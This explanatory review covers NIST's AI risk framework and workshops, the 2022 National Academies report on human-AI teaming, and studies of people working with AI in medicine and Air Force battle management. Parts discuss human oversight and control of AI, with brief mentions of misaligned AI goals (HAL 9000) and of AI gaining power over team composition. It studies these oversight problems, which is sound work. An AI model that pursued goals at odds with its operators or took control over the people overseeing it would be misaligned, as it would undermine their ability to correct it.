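The framework has counterparts to all four closing themes of the 2021 workshop. It recommends continued testing of deployed systems, human intervention when a system cannot correct its own errors, input from a broad set of interested parties, and attention to the social setting as well as the software. This overlap does not show that the workshop influenced the framework, because Tabassi's opening remarks in 2021 had already listed safety, security, interpretability, privacy, fairness, robustness and generalizability, which cover most of the characteristics later included in the framework.

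In the framework's summary, NIST credits public comments, a request for information and three workshops, but does not name the Academies' event. It does credit the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose recommendations Eric Horvitz of Microsoft presented in the 2021 keynote, but NIST could have read those in the commission's own report. Tabassi may well have taken ideas from the discussion. The clearest documented influence is that of NIST on the National Academies, whose 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning cites the framework and NIST's earlier taxonomy of AI risks in its preface.

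### A conflict between privacy and fairness

An auditor needs sensitive information about people to find out whether a system treats groups unequally. At the 2021 workshop, Ilya Mironov of Facebook described how attackers could extract names, addresses and other private data from the training data of GPT-2, an early language model. Much of what they recovered had appeared in the training data only once.

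One defense is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any individual. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 400 of 4,000 creditworthy applicants from a majority group (10 percent) and 8 of 40 from a minority group (20 percent). The group sizes are public, but the bank adds noise to the two counts of wrong refusals before giving them to an auditor. The standard method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

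| Privacy setting | Typical noise in each count | Effect on the majority's rate | Effect on the minority's rate | Chance that the minority appears to fare no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 1.4 people | 0.04 percentage points | 3.5 percentage points | About 1 percent |
| ε = 0.1 | 14 people | 0.4 percentage points | 35 percentage points | About 33 percent |

With the stronger protection, the auditor has a one in three chance of missing the disparity entirely. The majority's figure stays accurate under both settings, so nearly all of the loss of accuracy falls on the smaller group. Deleting the group labels would protect privacy further but make the audit impossible.

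NIST acknowledges that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which affects decisions about fairness. It asks organizations to resolve such conflicts openly and justify their choices, but does not tell them which value should take priority. One way to avoid this conflict is to let a trusted outsider examine the exact records and publish only a conclusion. Wing suggested in 2021 that NIST could foster a third-party repository for sensitive data. The repository could leak, but its auditors would have usable data.

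Even exact records would not determine which definition of fairness to use. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania told the workshop that no system can satisfy all the common mathematical definitions at once. If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another would repay a loan, a lender who approves exactly those people makes no mistakes but approves the groups at different rates. To equalize the rates, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not.

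### The 2024 workshop

The second NIST workshop met on June 11, 20 and 26 and July 2, 2024. According to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the workshop's planning committee was to look for ways of handling human and organizational risks that could go into more detailed guidance based on the framework.

In the session on testing, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind reported that most evaluations examined a model by itself and neglected the people who use it. Weidinger and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft agreed that evaluators tend to measure what is easy rather than what is important, but they disagreed about whether researchers still measure trustworthiness. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Wallach said that some had stopped, partly because they had concluded that there is no universal notion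 of it. Weidinger replied that researchers were still measuring it but now called it "safety". A framework built around trustworthiness would need more specific targets if Wallach is right, but mainly updated terms if Weidinger is.

Other speakers described how sensible safety measures can fail in the workplace. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Tara Behrend of Michigan State University gave the example of an AI system for training surgeons. Students were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding workers for an accident-free record can discourage them from reporting accidents. David Bates of Harvard University feared that people would watch AI less closely as it became more accurate.

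Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to ban systems that nobody can control after their release. The National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025) reports that in the final session, Ravi Parikh of the University of Pennsylvania objected that well-designed autonomous systems can bring significant benefits. Parikh was answering a demand for human control at all times, which is stricter than Rotenberg's ban because a system can operate without constant supervision and still have a reliable way to stop it.

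The speakers also differed on how specific the rules should be. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society praised the framework's flexibility because auditing methods were still changing. Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that clear, explicit rules are easier for new companies to follow and harder for established ones to evade.

The speakers discussed a New York City law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to have the tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Metcalf found that many companies had not posted an audit, and that job seekers would struggle to understand the published ones. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that the law did not cover disability, reportedly because disability discrimination was too hard to measure. If companies often ignore a legal duty that nobody enforces, they are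 unlikely to comply better with a voluntary framework. Daniel Ho of Stanford University proposed outside auditors who would themselves be audited.

No risk management framework may be able to address some risks. In the National Academies' *Widening Participation in the Design, Development, and Deployment of AI Tools* (2025), Christina Colclough of The Why Not Lab says that some of the dangers workers face come from weak labor rights, which risk management cannot fix.

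### NIST's changes in 2025 and 2026

NIST had also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that the center would be industry's main government contact for testing and research, and would make voluntary agreements with developers. Work on dangerous uses of AI continued after the change. A task force on AI and national security that the institute had formed grew to include more than ten agencies by May 2026.

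In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST says it is revising the framework. The change could affect the fairness characteristic, which the 2023 text explains partly in terms of equity. The 2024 workshop's advice on involving marginalized groups may also be harder to use in the more detailed guidance it was meant to inform.

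Some of NIST's newer projects address problems that the workshops raised. At the 2024 workshop, Ho warned that language models may have seen a test's questions during training. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a platform that will grade models on exclusive data, which should make this less likely. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) covers a draft four-stage method for organizations to design their own tests instead of using a standard one. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. Continued measurement was one of the themes in 2021.

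CAISI has also agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies are considering buying, according to NIST. This may affect developers more than the framework does, since a company that wants government business has a financial reason to do well in these evaluations.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST now calls its center the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", its new term for AI systems. But in December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI", so anyone searching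 for federal guidance now needs to try both terms.

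## The 2022 report on human-AI teaming for the Air Force

Psychologists had studied for decades how pilots and other operators watch a system less closely as it becomes more accurate, and the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to know what their findings meant for military AI. At the 2024 workshop for NIST, David Bates worried that people would do the same with AI.

An 11-member committee wrote the National Academies' consensus report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) on a fast nine-month schedule starting in May 2021. The Air Force Research Laboratory funded the study and asked the Academies to assess the research on people working with AI, find the gaps and set priorities. The committee's chair, Mica Endsley of SA Technologies, had developed several of the concepts the report relies on.

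The report is mainly about command and control, the work of directing forces. The US military wants to combine aircraft, ships, troops, satellites and cyber units in what it calls multi-domain operations. These operations produce more data than a commander's staff can read, and AI could sort the data, draft plans and suggest targets.

The committee began with four weaknesses of AI. It is brittle, meaning it can fail in situations its programming or training data did not cover. It perceives poorly in noisy conditions. It can have hidden biases. Machine learning also finds patterns without a model of cause and effect, so in the committee's view it cannot predict the results of an action. The committee concluded that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future" and that people would have to manage it carefully.

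That judgment was about the technology of 2021, and parts of it are out of date. The committee listed natural language among AI's perceptual difficulties, but large language models have since largely overcome that difficulty and can solve many problems unlike those in their training data. The claim about causes was too sweeping even then, since DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, already chose moves by simulating the positions that might follow. Brittleness is a more lasting concern in war, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which a system fails. The committee's case for studying human supervision also depends less on AI's weaknesses than it may seem, because supervision becomes harder as the machine improves.

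### Why people are poor monitors

The committee treated AI as a very capable form of automation, which let it draw on about 40 years of research. When automation works well, the operator has little to do and turns to other tasks, which is often why the organization bought it. When it fails, the workload jumps, and an operator who has been "out of the loop" takes longer to notice and understand the problem. Manual skills also fade without practice, and newcomers who have only supervised a machine may never acquire them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described these "ironies of automation" in 1983, observing that as automation becomes more advanced, its failures become harder to handle and operators are less prepared for them.

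Endsley calls this dilemma the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable and takes on more work, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to take over. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. The frequent errors keep its operators alert, and they catch 40. A better system makes only 10 errors, but its operators have stopped looking closely and catch two. Total errors fall by 80 percent, but uncaught errors fall by only 20 percent, from 10 to 8. The better system is still safer, but by much less than a test of the software alone would suggest.

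### Awareness, mental models and transparency

An operator needs situation awareness to take over in time. Endsley divides it into three levels. An air traffic controller first sees two aircraft on a screen (perception), then realizes that they are at the same altitude (comprehension), then foresees that their paths will cross in two minutes (projection). The committee cites a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. This count does not show how often researchers looked for such a link and failed to find one.

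Each team member needs the awareness that their job requires. A weather warning doesn't help if it reaches the supply officer but not the pilot. Members whose jobs overlap also need the same understanding of what those jobs share. People and AI systems can easily end up with different understandings because they take in different data and interpret them differently.

Situation awareness changes from minute to minute, while a mental model is a longer-lasting understanding of how something works, such as what a system can do and how it tends to fail. Teams perform better when their members have similar and accurate models of the task and of one another. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which software filled one of three roles in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what its human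 teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The human teammates also began to behave more like the software, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

If a machine keeps learning, an operator's accurate mental model of it can become wrong. The National Academies committee therefore emphasized transparency and distinguished between two kinds of information. *Display transparency* tells the operator in real time what the system is doing, for example that it is relying on radar alone and is about to turn north. *Explainability* covers the reasons for an action or recommendation, which people usually examine afterward. Operators seldom have time for a long explanation during a fast operation, so explanations mainly help them improve their mental models for the next mission. Computer scientists often call a model explainable if a specialist can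 question it after the fact, but this does little to help an operator who has only seconds to decide.

The evidence for display transparency is fairly good. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found that transparency reduced the harm from being out of the loop. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, showing people a software agent's reasoning increased their correct use of its advice by 11 percent and their correct rejection of it by 12 percent. Also showing the agent's uncertainty increased correct rejection by another 14 percent but correct use by only 2 percent. Information about uncertainty therefore seems most useful for helping people reject bad advice.

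Study findings conflict, however, on whether such information increases trust or workload. Some researchers doubt that people in combat have any attention to spare for it, and would instead provide it in briefings before a mission and reviews afterward. The committee left the timing to further research.

### Trust and shared errors

The committee defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It uses a 2004 framework by Lee and See, who describe three ways trust forms. People may trust a system because it makes them feel safe, because it resembles something familiar (it "talks like a pilot"), or because they understand how it reaches its conclusions. In some studies, even explanations with no meaningful new information led people to rely too heavily on a system. Trust also spreads through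 reputation and gossip, so an operator may have a firm opinion of a system before using it.

Operators' trust in a system should match its reliability, because those who trust it too much accept bad advice and those who trust it too little discard good advice and do the work by hand. But the National Academies committee cites studies in which well-matched trust did not improve performance. If an analyst and an AI system struggle with the same blurred images, knowing that the system is unreliable on them hardly helps the analyst. Relying on a system that is worse than the person can even make sense if it frees the person for something more important.

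Human and machine biases can also reinforce each other. An AI system trained on unrepresentative data may make a wrong recommendation, and people who see it become more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a system and an analyst working separately would each be wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 percent. But if the analyst sees the system's answer first and accepts half of its mistakes, both will be wrong in 5 percent. The National Academies committee concluded that people should not be regarded as independent judges of AI recommendations.

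### Who has control, and when

Designers can automate parts of a task: gathering and interpreting information, choosing an action, or carrying it out. According to the research the National Academies committee reviewed, help with information is the least likely to put an operator out of the loop, and automating the whole task is the most likely. Intermediate levels of automation improve the operator's awareness, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

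Critics, including the Defense Science Board in a 2012 report, have called classifications of these levels unscientific or too rigid. The committee considers the criticisms refuted and cites two authors, one of whom is its chair, Endsley. Its reply has merit, because designers have to decide what the human and the machine each do under any scheme, but a paper by the committee's own chair cannot settle the dispute.

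Control can also shift during a mission. In *adaptive* automation the system initiates the shift, and in *adaptable* automation the person does. In the few studies that compare them, adaptable automation generally does better on workload, performance and user preference, though a busy operator may not have time to make the switch. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which is adaptive, takes control of a fighter when a crash into the ground is imminent, and it has saved several lives. The pilot has no time to hand over control at that point, but knowing that the system is there could make pilots complacent.

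At the highest speeds, people work "on the loop", meaning they can switch a system off or change its behavior, but nobody expects them to step in before an error occurs. Defense Department policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean real-time control.

### A wrong recommendation

Suppose an air operations center uses AI to find mobile missile launchers. The developers trained it on data from a desert where heavy trucks traveling at night in evenly spaced groups were nearly always launchers. The military then uses it in a flooded region where relief agencies run tanker trucks at night in the same formation. Clouds block the cameras, but the system detects a convoy on radar. It recommends a strike with 96 percent confidence and predicts that the trucks will disappear into a tunnel in four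 minutes.

The confidence figure offers no protection, because the system calculates it from patterns in its training data and the convoy fits them. To catch the error, the operator must get through several steps:

| Step | What the operator needs to grasp or do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The recommendation rests on radar alone | The display shows the confidence figure but not its sources |
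| Comprehend | These may be relief trucks, which the system never learned to recognize | Hundreds of correct recommendations have made the operator trusting |
| Project | A strike might kill aid workers, while waiting might let a launcher escape | The four-minute deadline makes the delay look like the greater danger |
| Act | Refuse or postpone the strike and send a drone to look | There is too little time, or the operator lacks the authority |

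Now suppose the operator is busy with another mission and takes 30 seconds to notice the alert, 90 seconds to work out what it is based on and a minute to redirect a drone, which then needs three minutes to get below the clouds. The check would take six minutes, but the operator has only four. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies report, proposes measuring this kind of problem by dividing the time an AI system needs to resolve an uncertainty by the time available. The ratio should be far below 1, but for the whole team in this example it is 1.5.

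The operator must therefore decide without knowing what the trucks are, and the outcome may depend on a rule set months earlier. If the strike goes ahead unless the operator objects, human oversight adds little. If the strike requires positive identification, the military may let a real launcher escape but will not hit a relief convoy by default.

A NATO working group listed five conditions for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An operator with full authority to refuse the strike would still not have time to do so, and probably would not understand the situation.

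A warning that the system was outside its training conditions would help most, but a system that mistakes tankers for launchers may not detect anything unusual. The committee recognized this difficulty and asked for ways to show people when AI is near its limits, even if the AI cannot detect them itself. A simple partial remedy would be to record where, in what season and among what traffic the developers trained the system, and compare that record with the mission before it starts.

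### The dispute over "teammates"

The report's title implies that AI can belong to a team, an idea some researchers reject. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word "team" would mislead users about what a machine can do and leave them disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and people remain in control.

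The committee agreed that current AI fell well short of a good teammate, but still used the term. It defined a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and a common goal. A search dog can be a teammate even though it has no military authority and does not search as a person would, while a soldier's map cannot because it does nothing on its own. The committee said that calling AI a teammate does not make it human or equal to people, and that people should generally be in charge for ethical and practical reasons. It also advised against giving AI human-like features. It argued that the term is useful because it will lead designers to pay attention to communication, coordination and mutual support, which matter more as machines become more capable.

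The two sides agree on human control and differ mainly over whether the greater risk is that users will expect too much or that designers will neglect coordination. The comparison with dogs is helpful, but it makes AI seem more predictable than it is. Handlers can get to know a dog over months of training, whereas a software update can change an AI system's behavior overnight.

Another objection is that the committee never fully explained what a team is. In *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the report, Quandt (2023) found no theory of what teaming requires beyond ordinary interaction between a person and a machine. A person who sits at a station and follows instructions, unaware of the goal or of any collaborators, may contribute to the result without being part of a team. Quandt wanted a mathematical model of teaming before anyone integrates AI into teams. The example shows that having a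 role and contributing are not enough to make someone part of a team, but researchers can measure whether information reaches the right person in time without first agreeing on a definition.

Tsamados (2024) went further than the committee in one respect, arguing that people should think of control as the product of many agents working together, rather than of human supervision alone. This view fits the evidence that lone supervisors perform poorly, but it may also make it harder to determine who is responsible when a strike hits the wrong target.

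The committee wrote that good teammates need aligned goals, but that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". Members of a large military team have different tasks and therefore different immediate goals. The committee provisionally accepted such differences as long as the goals do not conflict and everyone understands the overall aim. Quandt shows why this is hard to apply. Soldiers may need to secure a position while pilots destroy a nearby target. Both goals serve the mission until the enemy abandons the target, when both should change.

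Most research on trust in machines assumes that the person and the machine share a goal. The committee wanted researchers to examine that assumption, and mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also described a subtler problem. When an AI system acts on more information than the operator has, its recommendation may look wrong even when it serves the mission, and the operator may reasonably distrust it. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) argue that newer AI agents, which can carry out long, open-ended plans, make the problem harder because agreeing on an output once is not enough, and people must keep checking alignment as the plan and its priorities change.

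### The 57 research objectives

The committee turned these problems into 57 research objectives, grouped by theme:

| Theme | What the research should provide |
|---|---|
| Models and metrics | Measures of how well teams work, and models that predict it |
| Team processes | Ways to assemble teams, align goals, communicate and coordinate |
| Situation awareness | A common picture for people and AI that can withstand enemy deception |
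| Transparency and explanation | Knowledge of what to show operators, how and when |
| Interaction | Ways to share tasks and to hand over control |
| Trust | Better measures of trust and distrust, and of how they change |
| Bias | Ways to detect and prevent errors that people and AI reinforce in each other |
| Training | Methods for training people and AI together |
| Development and testing | Better requirements, realistic testbeds and tests throughout a system's life |

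The report sorted its research objectives into near-term (1 to 5 years), mid-term (6 to 10 years) and far-term (11 to 15 years) groups. The most accessible and fundamental work comes first, followed by more advanced goals. Counting from 2022, the near term ends in about 2027 and the far term in about 2037.

One of the more original objectives is to measure an AI system's *over-promise rate*, the share of relevant situations in which it performs worse than its users had reason to expect. Suppose a developer claims that its system identifies vehicles in any weather, but the system falls short in 30 of 200 situations, 28 of them in fog. Its over-promise rate is 15 percent. If the developer stops claiming that it works in fog, only two failures count and the rate falls to 1 percent, although the software is no better. The measure rewards honest claims, so it is useful to an operator deciding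 when to rely on the system. But a developer could also score well by promising almost nothing, so buyers would need a separate measure of ability.

In its objective on "on-the-loop" control, the committee assumed that people will not be paying attention when something goes wrong, so it asked for ways to detect unusual events and quickly rebuild the operator's understanding. This is more realistic than telling operators to be vigilant, but it is difficult because the system would have to detect situations it was not trained for.

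Two objectives concern what AI should know about people. One is to find out whether AI performs better if it can track the state of its human teammate, for instance by noticing that an operator is overloaded, and how the person can then make sense of the changes in its behavior. The other is to find out whether people could guide AI by explaining their goals and intentions in ordinary language. This was speculative in 2022 but is now the normal way to use a language model, although the model may not act on what the user really intends.

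The committee also suggested that AI might coordinate a team by assembling it, swapping members in and out, passing messages to the right person and warning of conflicting goals. Letting AI decide who is on the team is hard to reconcile with the principle that people should have authority over AI, because it gives the system considerable power over the team's members. Warning of conflicting goals does not raise this problem, and seems the better place to start.

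The National Academies committee called its objectives "fundamental prerequisites" for safely introducing AI into critical operations. Taken literally, this would delay the safe use of AI in such operations until the late 2030s, yet the committee expected the military to begin adopting AI for limited purposes much sooner. The committee also said it could not fully prioritize the objectives because all were important, but a sponsor with a limited budget needs to know which work to do first.

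The US Navy later tried to answer that question. At the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, 23 experts from universities, companies and government, joined by three active-duty sailors, reduced the list to five priorities. They put two in the far term: giving AI an awareness of its human teammates, and forming development teams that combine different specialties. Forming these teams needs no scientific breakthrough, and the longer the Navy waits, the more systems will be built without advice from specialists in human behavior. The mid-term priority was finding better ways for people and AI to share tasks. In the near term, the experts wanted measures of how well human-AI teams perform and testbeds for trying them out. Much of the other research depends on these, because without them nobody can tell whether a new display or training method has improved a team.

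## What experiments since 2022 show about people working with AI

Civilian researchers have compared people, AI and the two together in hundreds of experiments, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. So far, these results have not supported a premise of the 2022 report *Human-AI Teaming*, that a well-managed combination of person and machine will beat either one alone.

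### Two large reviews

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The AI's own score is needed to tell whether the person added anything, but requiring all three scores excludes tasks that neither a person nor AI can do alone, where a combination might be most valuable.

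They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, an effect size equal to the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If test scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points. This puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, though the same *g* may matter far more in one job than in another.

People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, or 6.4 points on that imaginary test. But they scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people, so the first result may be somewhat inflated. They found no signs of publication bias in the second result.

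The results depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 higher, but with only 34 comparisons that gain could be due to chance. Few of the experiments had studied creative work, and the researchers hoped that generative AI would do better.

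A stronger predictor was which partner was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team of experimenters produced both results with the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |
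| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |

Generative AI has not fulfilled the hope for it so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, with data up to October 26, 2026. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. That second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without outliers. Peer-reviewed papers lag behind the technology, so many of the models in the review are probably well behind today's best.

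In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 review found better results when people and AI divided the work, which suggests that asking a person to approve or reject a complete answer makes poor use of both. This is a correlation, however, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

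Lack of practice may also explain the shortfall. *Human-AI Teaming* held that people need an accurate mental model of a machine, but many experiments leave little time to form one. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 review, argues that such experiments keep people from adapting how they work with the AI. If so, the averages may understate what an experienced team could do.

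### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a person answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 percent right, while an AI system gets 90 percent right. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 720 questions and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, where the AI is right 180 times and the person 80 times. The person sees the AI's answers and makes the final choice, so the result depends on how well he or she settles the disagreements:

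| What the person does when they disagree | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps his or her own answer | 800 |
| Tosses a coin | 850 |
| Picks the right answer 60 percent of the time | 876 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 900 |
| Picks the right answer 80 percent of the time | 928 |
| Always picks the right answer | 980 |

The coin toss reproduces the typical experimental result, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person must pick the right answer in more than 69 percent of disagreements (180 out of 260). Catching the AI's errors is not enough if the person also rejects too much good advice. For example, someone who catches half of the AI's 80 correctable errors gains 40 answers, but loses 54 if they also reject 30 percent of its 180 good corrections.

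If the two scores are swapped, the person reaches 900 by ignoring the AI and does better still by choosing well which advice to take. This may partly explain why combinations do well when the person is stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the person must settle more than 96 percent of disagreements correctly for the pair to do better than the AI alone. Even settling every disagreement correctly may not help if the two make the same mistakes. If the person also got all 100 of the 90 percent system's missed questions wrong, the pair could answer at most 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

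### Doctors and language models

Some of the most careful experiments are in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. Without knowing which group a physician was in, graders scored the final diagnosis, the evidence for and against the alternatives, and the proposed next steps.

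The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

That last figure is easy to overstate because it comes from three runs through six cases, using instructions the researchers had refined beforehand and patient information that clinicians had already organized into summaries. The physicians got no such instructions, and 29 of the 50 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

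A similar trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a better outcome. In it, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients in five cases, often with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional sources alone. The model may be more useful for reminding doctors of things to consider than for overturning a diagnosis they have already made.

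Later research has concentrated on how the model presents its advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial prompted by the result of Goh and colleagues, gave GPT-4 special instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for the model's advice. Physicians who saw the model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Either gain could be due to chance, but the study found large differences between formats. The 2024 review found no effect of explanations, while the 2026 review found that people improved more when the AI gave explanations.

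The trials of 2026 use harder cases and more realistic settings. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of complex cases. A reasoning model gave feedback to 53 of them, and the other 44 worked without AI. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared usual care with care assisted by AMIE, an experimental Google system. Such comparisons can show whether AI helps doctors, but researchers also need the AI's own score on the same cases to learn whether doctors using AI do better than the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from September 2026, still describes the evidence that language models improve physicians'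 performance as mixed.

Combining people and AI has had one clear success in medicine, by pooling many opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either people or models alone, because people and models make different errors, which partly cancel out. Pooling also means that no single doctor has to recognize when the machine is wrong, which was the hardest step in the 1,000-question example. But few clinics can consult several doctors and several models about every patient.

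### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force chose human-machine teams before much of this evidence was available. Aerospace America reports that an April 2025 doctrine note made human-machine teaming the service's approach to using AI. That year the Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, programmers from several companies and the Air Force write software for one step of battle management, and military crews try it in simulated combat.

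The public evidence consists of press releases and officers' remarks, which omit basic details such as how many crews took part and how graders decided that a plan was valid. But *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the release for the first event, reports that crews worked through a scenario without the software, then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to make crews seven times faster.

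| Event | Task | People alone | With AI, or AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Draft complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48 percent viable | Under a minute, 97 percent viable for the best tool |
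| MASH, May 2026 | Three steps in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time, by one officer's account |

Officials differed on how good the DASH 2 plans were. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Days later, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that not all of the software's plans were viable. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) observed that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. The general expected that people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable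 future", but that the error rate would fall once developers had more than two weeks to work.

Checking the tools' solutions could cancel much of the gain in speed. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output.

By DASH 3, the best tool seemed to have overtaken the crews, with 97 percent of its plans viable against their 48 percent, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). But this compares the best of several tools with the crews overall, and the test conditions favored the tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organizers deliberately put crews under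 stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. The winning company had carefully reformatted that material for its software. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which the software had handled poorly in DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

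None of these statements gives scores comparing crews using AI with AI alone, so they don't settle whether teaming is better. If 97 percent of a tool's plans are viable and only 48 percent of its operators' plans are, the operators could easily make the tool's plans worse by editing them. They could also catch the few errors that would kill people. The Air Force would have to measure both effects to know whether the operators help.

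The 2026 events have added little on this. After the May event, which linked three companies' tools in sequence, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The release on the next sprint (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*) reports that a well-designed team can free up an operator's attention, but gives no performance figures.

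### What held up in the 2022 report

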